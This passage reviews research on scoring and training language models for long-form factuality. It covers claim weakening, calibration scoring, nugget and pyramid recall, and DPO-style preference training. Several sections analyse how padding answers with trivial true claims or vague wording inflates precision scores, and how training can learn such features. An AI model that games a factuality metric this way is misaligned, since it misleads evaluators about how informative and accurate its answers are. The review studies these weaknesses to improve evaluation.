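Yona and colleagues score short answers against a list of correct ones, ordered from specific to vague. For the actress Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer is accurate if it matches any entry. It also gets an informativeness score of

$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)},$$

where $i$ is its position in the list, or 0 if it matches nothing. The evaluator chooses $\lambda$, which sets how quickly credit falls with each step.

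Accuracy alone would favour "the twentieth century" for Dahl's birth, but expected informativeness can favour a more specific answer. With $\lambda=0.5$ and the chances from the first table, expected informativeness is 0.10 for the exact date, 0.36 for the year, 0.35 for the decade and 0.22 for the century, so the year is the best answer. With $\lambda=0.2$, the decade is best, at 0.64 against 0.49 for the year. The score discourages both false precision and empty answers, but the best level of detail depends on the chosen value of $\lambda$.

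A language model wrote such lists for 12,452 questions, using descriptions from the database Wikidata. The researchers checked the lists for 124 questions and found every answer correct, but about 6% of these lists included a trivial answer, such as "a music label" when the question was which music label represents a singer.

They also tested a way of choosing how much detail to give. The model answers the question several times, and a second prompt asks for what the answers have in common. The three dates for Mark Bils would yield "1958". This method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, and balanced accuracy and informativeness better than letting the model say it doesn't know. With ordinary answers, counting the vaguer entries as correct made little difference, because models usually gave a specific answer even when it was wrong.

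Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, extend this idea to long texts. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. For each doubtful claim, it writes a series of weaker versions, ending with no claim, and keeps the most specific version that meets a confidence threshold. Then it rewrites the text.

To measure what remains, they count how many people or things a claim could describe. If $E$ is the set of all people and $E_c$ the set of those who fit claim $c$, its information is

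$$I(c)=1-\frac{\log|E_c|}{\log|E|}.$$

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. These counts give "born in London" a score of 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0. The score is Core's informativeness weight divided by a constant, with the probability taken from a database count instead of a language model.

When both methods retained the same amount of information, weakening claims left fewer errors than deleting them. The share of unsupported claims was 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on LongFact, averaged over five models and the range of thresholds.

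GPT-5.6 Sol compared 100 pairs of original and weakened answers blind, judging each pair three times. By majority, it found the weakened answer more useful in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human annotator agreed with the majority on 25 of the 30 pairs that both judged. But for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, the original was judged more useful 12 times and the weakened answer 3 times. Goren and colleagues suggest that these originals often had no more errors than the weakened answers and contained more information. If so, weakening will probably help less as models improve, at least on questions like these.

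At high thresholds, weakening claims can also turn them into filler. One essay on what would happen if gravity halved first predicted slimmer columns and taller buildings. At a threshold of 90, this became "buildings would be designed with structural elements", which is certainly true but useless.

### Calibration-Aware Generation

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, train models to judge each step of their written reasoning before they answer. Their method, Calibration-Aware Generation, uses VeriScore to check the claims in each step and labels the step "reliable" if a large enough share passes. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to rely on the reliable steps, with instructions to "downweight, soften, or omit" whatever depends on the others. The model learns to produce the steps, the labels and the revised answer together.

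On 1,000 training examples, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The best threshold for "reliable" was a pass rate of around 40% to 50%, so a step could count as reliable even when half of its claims had failed. Stricter thresholds removed too much useful content.

This table shows the averages over five test sets before and after the first stage of training:

| Model | Precision | Recall, capped at K | F1@K |
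|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 → 64.1 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 60.6 → 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 → 70.8 | 79.4 → 73.1 | 65.6 → 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 78.8 | 67.5 → 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 → 70.4 | 67.7 → 79.0 | 61.5 → 71.8 |

Precision rose by 7 to 11 points. The two smaller Qwen models recovered part of the lost recall in a second stage, in which they learned from a larger one.

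Luo and colleagues describe the loss of information as minimal, but the three Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, which gives reason to doubt this. Recall is capped at $K$ supported claims, so if $K$ is 20, an answer that falls from 50 supported claims to 20 keeps the same recall score. The recall figures therefore don't measure how much detail was lost. Some of the missing text was surely wrong or wordy, but a count of supported claims before and after would have shown how much correct information was also lost.

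VeriScore also supplied both the training labels and the final scores. If it doesn't count softened claims, softening a claim that would have failed raises precision even though the doubtful statement is still in the text.

### Scoring stated confidence

A score has to take account of the writer's stated confidence if it is to reward only justified hedges. Proper scoring rules do this, and a writer gets the best expected score under them by stating the probability they really believe.

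The Brier score is a simple example. If the writer gives a claim probability $p$, the penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the claim is true and $p^2$ if it is false. When the writer's real belief is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the writer says, so the penalty is smallest when $p=q$.

Of the ten claims in the earlier answer, six are nearly certain and right, and four are guesses, one of which is right. A careful writer gives each of the six 95% confidence and each guess 25%. Another writer says "probably" about every claim, which a reader takes to mean 70%. A third states every claim with 99% confidence.

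| Stated confidence | Precision, hedges stripped | Precision, possibilities accepted | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for six claims, 25% for four | 70% | 100% | 0.08 |
| 70% for all ten | 70% | 100% | 0.21 |
| 99% for all ten | 70% | 70% | 0.29 |

Factual precision can't distinguish a careful writer from one who hedges every claim, however the tool treats hedges. But the Brier penalty is almost three times as high for the writer who hedges every claim, even though 70% is the best single probability to assign to all ten claims.

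A proper scoring rule doesn't stop padding if the writer chooses the claims. Adding ten trivial truths, stated with certainty, to ten other claims would halve the average penalty. Band and colleagues avoid this by scoring readers' forecasts on questions that the writer doesn't choose. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make forecasts whose probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

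Training such a model took two stages. In the first, Llama 2 7B wrote many paragraphs on each topic. Another model summarised them, giving each claim a level of confidence that depended on how many paragraphs contained it, and Llama learned to write such summaries. In the second stage, a simulated reader saw the text and then a related question. The reward, a proper scoring rule, was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. The trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This also held on biographies, which were not part of its training.

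Suppose a reader is asked which decade Dahl was born in, and the answer is the 1950s. A text that gives the 1950s with 95% confidence lets the reader assign 0.95 to the right decade, for a reward of −0.05. If the text gives only "the twentieth century", the reader must spread the probability evenly over ten decades, and the reward is −2.30. Adding trivial claims about Dahl wouldn't change either reward.

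## Length and coverage in ordinary model answers

When users ask a model for a longer answer, factual precision usually falls a little, because the model adds details it is less likely to get right. Precision therefore favours models that give short answers, even when nobody is trying to raise the score. Measuring recall against a reference list of facts that a good answer should contain corrects for this and gives no credit for trivial or repeated claims. But such lists are hard to draw up, and padding still raises precision, which is half of the score that combines precision and recall.

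### Longer answers from the same model

For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of the 183 people from FActScore's 2023 evaluation, and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from about 100 to about 500 words. Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

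The researchers built a tool to check the claims. It compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and, if the page doesn't support it, runs one Google search. On 786 claims, its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore's checker.

The four-point drop in precision means that the share of unsupported claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, a 500-word biography has almost five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one, and almost nine times as many unsupported ones. The additional 400 words would be about 89.5% accurate. If GPT-4o had filled them with trivial truths instead, the precision of the whole biography would have risen to 98.9%.

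So GPT-4o did not, on balance, pad its longer answers with safe claims, though it did write some filler. Its 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru already praises "his commitment to justice and legal reform". The 200-word version has similar praise, but also wrongly says that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. The shorter version dates his term from February 2010.

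### Three possible causes

Min and colleagues had suggested that early mistakes in a biography lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing facts in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and letting GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but that of the second fell by only half a point, and the rest of the biography was slightly more accurate (91.2% against 90.8%). In unaltered biographies, an unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no clear effect on later claims. A wrong birth date is a mild test, though, because a model that starts by giving someone the wrong profession might well go on to invent career details that fit it.

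The second possibility was that models become less accurate because they have already written a lot. The researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths, followed by a roughly 200-word section on the person's career. The career section was about 92.5% accurate after a short first section and 92.3% after a long one.

The third explanation was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. The researchers tested this by comparing 400 words on one topic with 400 words split between two, covering the same topics in equal amounts overall. Splitting the text raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, for example from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career. Since the total length was the same, the difference must come from how much the model had to write on each topic.

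This is good evidence that running out of facts matters more than the other two causes, at least for GPT-4o, the only model in the main experiments. But some of the decline may reflect missing evidence, because the tool counts an unconfirmed detail as an error, and Wikipedia and a single search are less likely to confirm an obscure detail of someone's childhood than a famous role.

### Comparing models that write at different lengths

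If one model writes five times as much as another, their scores on biographies could differ by four points even if they know the same amount. If they score the same, the wordier one probably knows more. Asking both for the same length removes most of the problem, but Song and colleagues objected that people don't use models that way. A sensible compromise is to test models at their usual length, publish the number of claims, and repeat the test at a fixed length if the scores are close.

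The error rates and numbers of correct claims in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 suggest that, in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, o3 made roughly 8.8 claims per answer, 1.1 of them wrong, while gpt-5-thinking made roughly 7.5, 0.3 of them wrong. The newer model thus made about 15% fewer claims, and its precision was about eight points higher. In GPT-4o's biographies, a fivefold difference in length changed precision by only four points, so shorter answers can explain very little of the improvement.

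The GPT-6 Astra card reports the share of answers with any error, which depends much more on length than an error rate per claim does. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 18% of answers with ten claims contain an error, as do about 55% of answers with forty. Readers therefore need to know the number of claims even more for this figure.

### Nuggets and a length allowance

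Neither figure measures what an answer left out. To measure that, an evaluator needs a list of what the answer should have contained. Question-answering contests used such lists long before language models wrote essays. *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2003) describes one such contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the standards institute NIST organises. Some questions asked for definitions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?" These have no single right answer, so NIST needed a way to give partial credit.

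In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees tested a method for scoring answers on 25 questions. An assessor lists the facts, called nuggets, that belong in the definition and marks as vital those that a good answer must contain. Later work calls the others "okay". The assessor then checks each answer for every nugget, counting a nugget once even if the answer repeats it. Recall is the share of vital nuggets found.

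Recall alone would not do, because a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. The obvious complement was to divide the number of nuggets found by the number of facts in the answer, but assessors found it unworkable to count every fact. Voorhees used length instead. An answer gets an allowance of $A=100$ characters, not counting spaces, for every nugget it contains, vital or not. If its length $L$ is within the allowance, precision is 1. Otherwise, the published formula simplifies to

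$$\text{precision}=1-\frac{L-A}{L}=\frac{A}{L}.$$

One sample answer, about the actor Christopher Reeve, contains two of the three vital nuggets and one non-vital nugget. It also includes the fragment "the name attraction" and a line about a television remake of *Rear Window*, neither of which matches a nugget on the list. The answer has about 170 characters, well within its allowance of 300, so this filler does not lower its score.

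Beyond the allowance, filler lowers the score, though not by much. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, gives the combined score as

$$F=\frac{10\,PR}{9P+R},$$

which treats recall $R$ as three times as important as precision $P$. An answer that fits five nuggets into 500 characters and covers half of the vital ones scores 0.53. Another 500 characters of filler would halve its precision but lower the score only to 0.50.

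The relative weight of recall and precision can decide which system ranks first. In the trial, which treated recall as five times as important as precision, a system whose answers averaged 936 characters came first and one whose answers averaged 165 came fourth. When precision counted for more, the system with shorter answers came first. The scores were also noisy. At TREC 2003, which had 50 definition questions, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.1 before NIST could be 95% confident that one system was better, and few pairs differed by that much.

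Factual precision became practical once language models could count the facts in an answer. But replacing length with a count of claims reversed the effect of filler. Trivial true statements used to count against an answer by using up its length allowance, and now each one counts as a correct claim.

### Pyramids

NIST's assessors decided which facts were vital. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau instead have several people summarise the same documents, and weight each fact by the number of summaries that contain it. Of four summaries of news reports on the Lockerbie bombing, all mentioned the accusation against two Libyans and three gave its date, 1991, so these facts have weights of 4 and 3. The method is called the "pyramid" because many facts appear in only one summary and few appear in all of them.

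The score is the total weight of a summary's facts, divided by the highest total possible with the same number of facts. Facts outside the pyramid have weight zero, so padding lowers the score. Suppose the pyramid has two facts of weight 4 and three of weight 3. A summary with one fact of each weight scores 7 out of a possible 8, or 88%. Adding two filler facts would lower the score to 7 out of 14, or 50%.

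A summary containing a single top fact would score 100%, so the score rewards brevity, as factual precision does. This had little effect in the original study because all the summaries were about 100 words long.

Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that a reliable pyramid needs at least five summaries. Four summaries yielded 34 to 40 distinct facts and ten yielded about 60, so additional summaries were still contributing new facts. One summary scored 0.76 against a pyramid built from three others, but only 0.52 against a pyramid built from nine. Writing at least five summaries for each question in a large test set is a lot of work.

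### Automated lists

Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, use GPT-4o to do the assessor's work. Their tool, AutoNuggetizer, builds a list of at most 30 nuggets from the relevant documents. It labels each one vital or okay, keeps the top 20, and marks which of them an answer contains. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. It has no precision term, and the researchers state that they do not consider hallucinations. A 400-word limit on each answer restricted the room for filler.

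One sample question is how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The claim that they captured people and supplied them to European traders appears at least four times in GPT-4o's answer. A tool that extracts claims sentence by sentence would probably count each occurrence, but AutoNuggetizer credits the nugget once.

However, the list also contains repeats. Its nine vital nuggets include both that the rulers "waged wars to capture more slaves" and that they "captured slaves from raids and wars", so one sentence can count twice.

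Writing the list seems harder to automate than checking answers against it. Pradeep and colleagues report that when human assessors edited GPT-4o's lists and GPT-4o did only the matching, the average correlation between its rankings of the answers to a question and the human rankings rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Editing a list took about an hour per question, while writing one entirely by hand took about two and a half hours.

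Liu and colleagues built their lists of reference facts without anyone choosing which facts an answer should include. Four language models answered 649 prompts from real users, and the researchers' tool, VeriFact, kept every claim it could confirm. For another 447 questions, the facts came from highly rated Reddit answers. The lists are long, averaging 71 facts for the user prompts and 64 for the Reddit questions.

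In one example from their benchmark, Llama 3.1 70B was asked why English was not the official language of the United States. It replied that English was the most widely spoken language but had no official status at the federal level, and it gave no reason. All of its claims passed, so its precision was perfect, but its recall was 33.7%.

Even that recall looks too high. The printed answer is a single sentence, but a third of an average-length list would be more than twenty facts. Unless the answer was longer than the sentence shown, many of the reference facts must have been near-duplicates, which inflate recall just as repeated claims inflate precision.

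VeriFact also repairs claims that lost a condition during extraction. In one example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out "if the demand for gold as jewelry were to disappear". In a sample of 451 claims that SAFE extracted, 12.7% were incomplete. When annotators completed such claims in another set of answers, about a quarter of the verdicts changed, with far fewer claims supported and many more contradicted. An ordinary answer can thus gain precision because the extractor left out parts of its claims. The effect is probably no more than about three percentage points, since a quarter of 12.7% is 3.2%.

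In *ICAT*, Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025) measure coverage against a list of aspects instead of facts. In their example, an answer about whether coffee is healthy can have perfect precision while covering only the benefits and leaving out the risks. ICAT checks the claims, matches the supported ones to the aspects, and combines precision with the share of aspects covered. If no list exists, a language model generates up to ten aspects.

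Aspects are easier to list than facts, and repeating a claim does not increase coverage, but a vague claim may be enough to cover an aspect. "Coffee has some health benefits" and "coffee has some health risks" could get a perfect score by covering both sides of the question with two supported claims. When a language model did the matching, coverage scores correlated with human judgments at 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the model and the evidence source. Correlations in this range make the scores useful for comparing systems but weak for judging a single answer.

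### Importance-weighted recall

Jafari and colleagues return to individual facts and add two things that VeriFact's lists lack, a step that removes duplicates and a rating of importance. Their method has five steps:

1. Retrieve documents for the question. The source is Wikipedia for biographies and Google Search for LongFact.
2. Have a language model extract short facts from each passage.
3. Group facts that say nearly the same thing and keep one from each group.
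4. Have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question, $r$, and for salience, $s$, which is how central the fact is to the topic.
5. Check which facts the answer states or clearly implies.

The importance of a fact is

$$w=\alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4}+\beta\,\frac{s-1}{4},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has no weight.

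Suppose the list for Ingrid Dahl has four facts, with $\alpha=\beta=1$. Her biography gave the wrong year for the orchestra and left out her birth and her teaching.

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl won the Nordic Strings Prize in 1983 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | yes |
| Dahl joined the Oslo Philharmonic in 1976 | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | no |
| Dahl was born in 1953 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | no |
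| Dahl taught summer courses in Bergen | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | no |

Plain recall is one in four, or 25%. Weighted recall is higher, at 2.00 out of 5.75, or 35%, because the biography included the most important fact.

To exclude trivial facts, the extraction instructions ask for specific or unusual ones and tell the model to avoid "general statements that apply to many things". This may exclude too much. Their sample passage begins by saying that Adam Brody is an American actor, but the sample list of facts omits this, although it is what a reader would most need to know.

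### The results and a suspiciously low precision

The researchers tested six models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Besides biographies and LongFact, they used LongForm, a collection of prompts that a language model wrote to fit existing texts. Each cell gives the figures for biographies, LongFact and LongForm, in that order.

| Model | Precision | Plain recall | Claims per reference fact |
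|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0%, 35.9%, 22.7% | 5.0%, 30.3%, 5.3% | 3.2, 4.1, 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0%, 34.4%, 27.7% | 9.9%, 31.8%, 8.5% | 3.3, 4.7, 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3%, 36.5%, 20.1% | 3.0%, 34.7%, 4.4% | 2.8, 5.3, 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9%, 35.5%, 20.7% | 4.8%, 37.9%, 6.2% | 2.5, 4.6, 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3%, 38.6%, 33.4% | 9.1%, 42.6%, 7.2% | 2.5, 5.2, 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1%, 28.6%, 24.5% | 10.9%, 44.4%, 8.3% | 3.1, 8.1, 3.1 |

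The best precision on biographies was 14.1%, though GPT-4o was more than 90% accurate about the same 183 people in the length experiment. GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model, but not by enough to explain a gap of nearly 80 points, so the difference must come largely from the evidence. The length experiment ran a new search for each claim that Wikipedia did not support, whereas Jafari and colleagues judged every claim against the documents they had already retrieved for the question. Most claims failed because those documents didn't mention them; far fewer were contradicted.

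Recall on biographies was just as surprising, at 11% or less. Even a mediocre biography should cover more than 11% of the facts in a good account of the person, so retrieval may often have found the wrong pages, or pages with little about the person. The figures are more useful for comparing the six models than for estimating how often any of them is wrong.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. This holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Their more useful finding is that models cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. This suggests that plain recall makes many omissions look worse than they are.

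The LongFact results also show that extra length can achieve little. The ratios and the average list of 7.4 reference facts imply that Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was less than two points higher, or roughly an eighth of one reference fact per answer, and its precision was ten points lower. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 30.4% for Gemini and 36.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

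Stronger models still leave out a lot. On GAMUT, whose questions are about images, Chen and colleagues report a best score of 58.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naming the subject of the image helped all models by about the same amount, so the models' ranking seems to depend mostly on their knowledge of the subject.

### Padding an answer that has a reference list

Take the earlier answer with 15 of 30 claims supported, and suppose it covers 5 of 20 reference facts.

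| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 45 trivial truths added | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| All errors deleted | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Five missing reference facts added | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

F1 can't exceed 0.40 while recall stays at 0.25, however much filler the writer adds. Five useful facts raise it far more than 45 trivial ones. Under F1@K with $K=60$, by contrast, the same filler raised the score from 0.33 to 0.89.

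The protection is weaker for a thorough answer. The gain in F1 from a small increase in precision is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial P}=\frac{2R^2}{(P+R)^2},$$

which grows with recall. If the answer had covered 18 of the 20 reference facts, the same padding would have raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.85. Reference facts therefore do little to stop a writer who has covered the expected points from hiding errors among trivial truths.

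Closing this gap would require a different precision term. The judge in Jafari and colleagues' method already records which claims helped cover each reference fact, so an evaluator could also report the share of claims that helped cover at least one fact. Filler would lower that share, as it used up the length allowance in 2003, but so would any interesting detail missing from the reference list.

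### Facts missing from the list

A true fact does not raise an answer's recall if the list of reference facts lacks it. Suppose Dahl's biography mentions a tour that only a local newspaper reported, and the search misses that newspaper. The tour then adds nothing to recall, and in Jafari and colleagues' method it also lowers precision, because the same documents supply both the reference facts and the evidence.

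The source of the list can matter more than which model is being tested. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o's recall was 77% on lists drawn from language models' answers and 17% on lists drawn from Reddit, although its precision was similar on both (85% and 81%). GPT-4o had helped write the lists drawn from models' answers, which may have inflated its recall on them. But Mistral's largest model, which had not helped, had a similar gap (67% against 17%). The questions also differ, but the most likely explanation is that language models tend to mention the same facts as one another, while people answering on Reddit tend to mention different ones. Measuring recall against a list drawn from models' answers would then give little credit for facts that other models left out.

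Researchers have also had little data for testing these recall measures. Dejl and colleagues found that existing recall benchmarks did not include answers labelled for completeness, because their makers wanted to rank models, not check the measures. Dejl's team therefore had to test its own measures on roughly labelled data, which could show whether a score was consistent with the label but not whether the score was accurate.

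## Training on preferences ranked by claim scores

Training a model to prefer its more precise answers usually reduces the number of false claims it writes. The answers don't necessarily get shorter, and in several early experiments the number of correct claims also rose. Most of the studies only counted claims, but two had a judge compare whole answers. In one of these, a model that had gained correct claims won only 37.8% of comparisons with its original version.

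### How ranked answers become training data

The model answers each request several times, and a tool such as FActScore scores every answer. Each training pair consists of a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer to the same request, so ten answers give up to 45 pairs.

Most studies then use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, DPO minimises

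$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right).$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model now gives the whole answer, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability it gave before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far training can move the model from its original state. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

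The formula uses only the ranking, so a pair with scores of 100% and 75% counts the same as one with 76% and 75%. The ranking also doesn't identify which claims caused the difference in scores, so the model can learn any feature that tends to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, including length and vagueness.

Suppose one answer about Ingrid Dahl is the original biography, with six of eight claims supported. The other is:

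> Ingrid Dahl is a Norwegian cellist. She joined the Oslo Philharmonic in the 1970s.

All four of the shorter answer's claims hold, so it wins by 100% to 75%. It is less than half as long as the other answer, gives a decade where the other gives the wrong year, and omits both the doubtful claim about Vienna and the prize that made her famous. DPO makes this kind of answer more likely and makes the true sentence about the prize less likely, because that sentence is in the rejected answer.

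Chen and colleagues describe the same tendency in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. More precise answers are often shorter because they leave out false statements, and the model then learns from DPO to write much shorter answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) measured a similar effect when teaching models new facts, with preferred answers that followed a short template. Average length fell from 28 words to 15 as the model stopped giving reasons for its answers. Many rejected answers were correct and gave reasons, so training had also discouraged giving reasons. The paper's own correction made answers too long. By the end of training, they averaged 382 words, and one repeated the same phrase 113 times.

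### The first experiments

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 1 and Llama 2, on biographies and medical answers. They ranked them with either FActScore or a score that needed no reference text. For the second score, a model turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one.

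The table gives Llama 2's correct and incorrect claims per answer, with precision in brackets. The first row shows a version trained on the sampled answers without ranking.

| Method | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 12.19 and 5.19 (70.1%) | 11.75 and 6.75 (63.5%) |
| Ranked by FActScore | 17.06 and 2.00 (89.5%) | 12.53 and 3.47 (78.3%) |
| Ranked by confidence | 11.31 and 2.06 (84.6%) | 11.41 and 4.80 (70.4%) |
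| Meta's chat version | 19.03 and 6.41 (74.8%) | 9.63 and 5.50 (63.6%) |
| Inference-time intervention | 18.50 and 5.75 (76.0%) | 10.97 and 4.06 (73.0%) |
| DoLa | 13.41 and 5.84 (69.6%) | 9.72 and 4.38 (69.0%) |

The last two methods change how a model generates text without retraining it on ranked answers. Only ranking by FActScore both increased the number of correct claims and reduced the number of incorrect ones. The other methods improved one count at the expense of the other. The pattern was the same for Llama 1, whose biographies went from 13.78 correct and 12.16 incorrect claims to 14.81 correct and 3.75 incorrect. Training on precision can therefore improve accuracy without reducing the number of correct claims.

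To check that the gain was real, Tian and colleagues paid people to count the facts and errors in Llama 1's answers. Precision rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical answers. The researchers conclude that the models had not exploited the evaluation. The human counts are convincing evidence that the models had not exploited the checker's mistakes, but a person counting facts would accept "Dahl is a musician" just as FActScore does. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to check whether the medical claims were relevant to the question. They skipped this step for biographies because practically every claim was about the right person, but trivial claims would be too.

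One of the paper's samples suggests that preference training may change the content of biographies, though a single sample can't show how common this is. Before the training, Llama 1's biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig names an art school and a year for the start of her interest in film. After training on preferences ranked by FActScore, the biography says that she "started acting at a young age" and names the same two films twice.

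Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tried five preference methods on two chat models, again with biographies ranked by FActScore. In eight of the ten combinations, the biographies had more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones after training. With DPO, for example, Llama 3 8B went from 33.86 correct and 5.43 incorrect claims (86.4%) to 35.77 correct and 3.20 incorrect (91.9%). But accuracy on short factual questions fell in all ten combinations.

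Yuan and colleagues considered whether the models had started writing vague praise, such as that Einstein's "insights are unparalleled". They compared the words each trained model chose with those the original would have chosen. On open-ended questions unlike the training data, fewer than a third as many words changed as on biographies. They conclude that the training carried over too weakly, not that it distorted the answers. But their test counts changed words without measuring whether the new ones are vaguer. This limitation matters most for biographies, where the most words changed.

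### FLAME and the length of answers

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) combined training for factual precision with ordinary training for helpfulness. This kind of work usually ranks a model's own answers, and their pilot study shows why. They trained a small Llama 2 to prefer biographies written with access to Wikipedia, and its precision fell from 35.7% (13.5 correct claims and 23.7 incorrect) to 23.5% (12.7 and 34.9). The researchers suggest that this taught the model to make claims about things it hadn't learned.

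For the main experiment, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on pairs ranked for helpfulness, pairs ranked by the share of correct claims, or both. The claims, precision and length below are for biographies. The paper gives no unit for length, but it seems to be characters. For the win rate, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses to 805 general instructions with those of the model trained only for helpfulness.

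| Preference training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision | Length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 1,221 | 27.1% |
| Helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 1,494 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 1,166 | 40.8% |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 1,395 | 51.7% |

Training for precision alone made the biographies slightly shorter and removed 1.3 correct claims along with 2.9 incorrect ones. The win rate still rose from 27.1% without preference training to 40.8%, so the training didn't make the model less useful in general. It may have helped that the researchers discarded factuality pairs whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale, which should exclude many pairs where a nearly empty answer ranks above a full one.

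Answer length was a poor guide to detail. On the 241 instructions that called for facts, precision training lengthened the answers from 969 to 1,192, but the number of claims fell from 45.7 to 36.5, so the answers used about 50% more text per claim. Correct claims rose slightly, from 16.7 to 17.5, while incorrect ones fell from 29.0 to 19.0. The paper doesn't specify whether the extra text was useful explanation or empty phrasing.

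Lin and colleagues also tried to keep sentences such as "Of course." out of the factuality score by having a model pick the factual sentences first. This made the biographies worse, with 25.5 correct claims and 36.8 incorrect, compared with 23.7 and 30.3 without this step. They attribute this to the model often picking the wrong sentences.

### Learning only from the correct sentences

DPO reinforces the errors in a preferred answer along with its true statements. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, then trains the model only on the correct sentences of preferred answers and the incorrect sentences of rejected ones. The other sentences can be left out of the training formula because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences. In the Dahl example, training would no longer discourage the sentence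 about the prize.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write 32 answers to each of about 8,000 questions, and paired the best with the worst. On 177 new questions, the total number of correct sentences rose from 461 to 548 and incorrect ones fell from 476 to 161, raising precision from 49.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary DPO on the same data, without masking, reached 68.4%, with 447 correct sentences and 206 incorrect, so masking preserved more correct content, as intended. But the model that labelled these sentences had also ranked the training answers. Under FActScore, precision on the same questions rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%. Correct claims per answer barely changed (5.95 to 5.90), while incorrect ones fell from 21.29 to 18.59.

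The biographies lost a lot of detail:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FActScore | F1@K, with K = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.3% | 0.45 |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 15.93 | 23.97 | 38.0% | 0.48 |
| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.4% | 0.46 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the average counts. Mask-DPO has the highest precision, but it lost 28% of the correct claims, and its F1@K is hardly better than the original's.

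The labels also count a sentence that contains no facts as correct, so adding filler such as "I hope this helps" raises an answer's score. If that answer is preferred, training makes the filler more likely.

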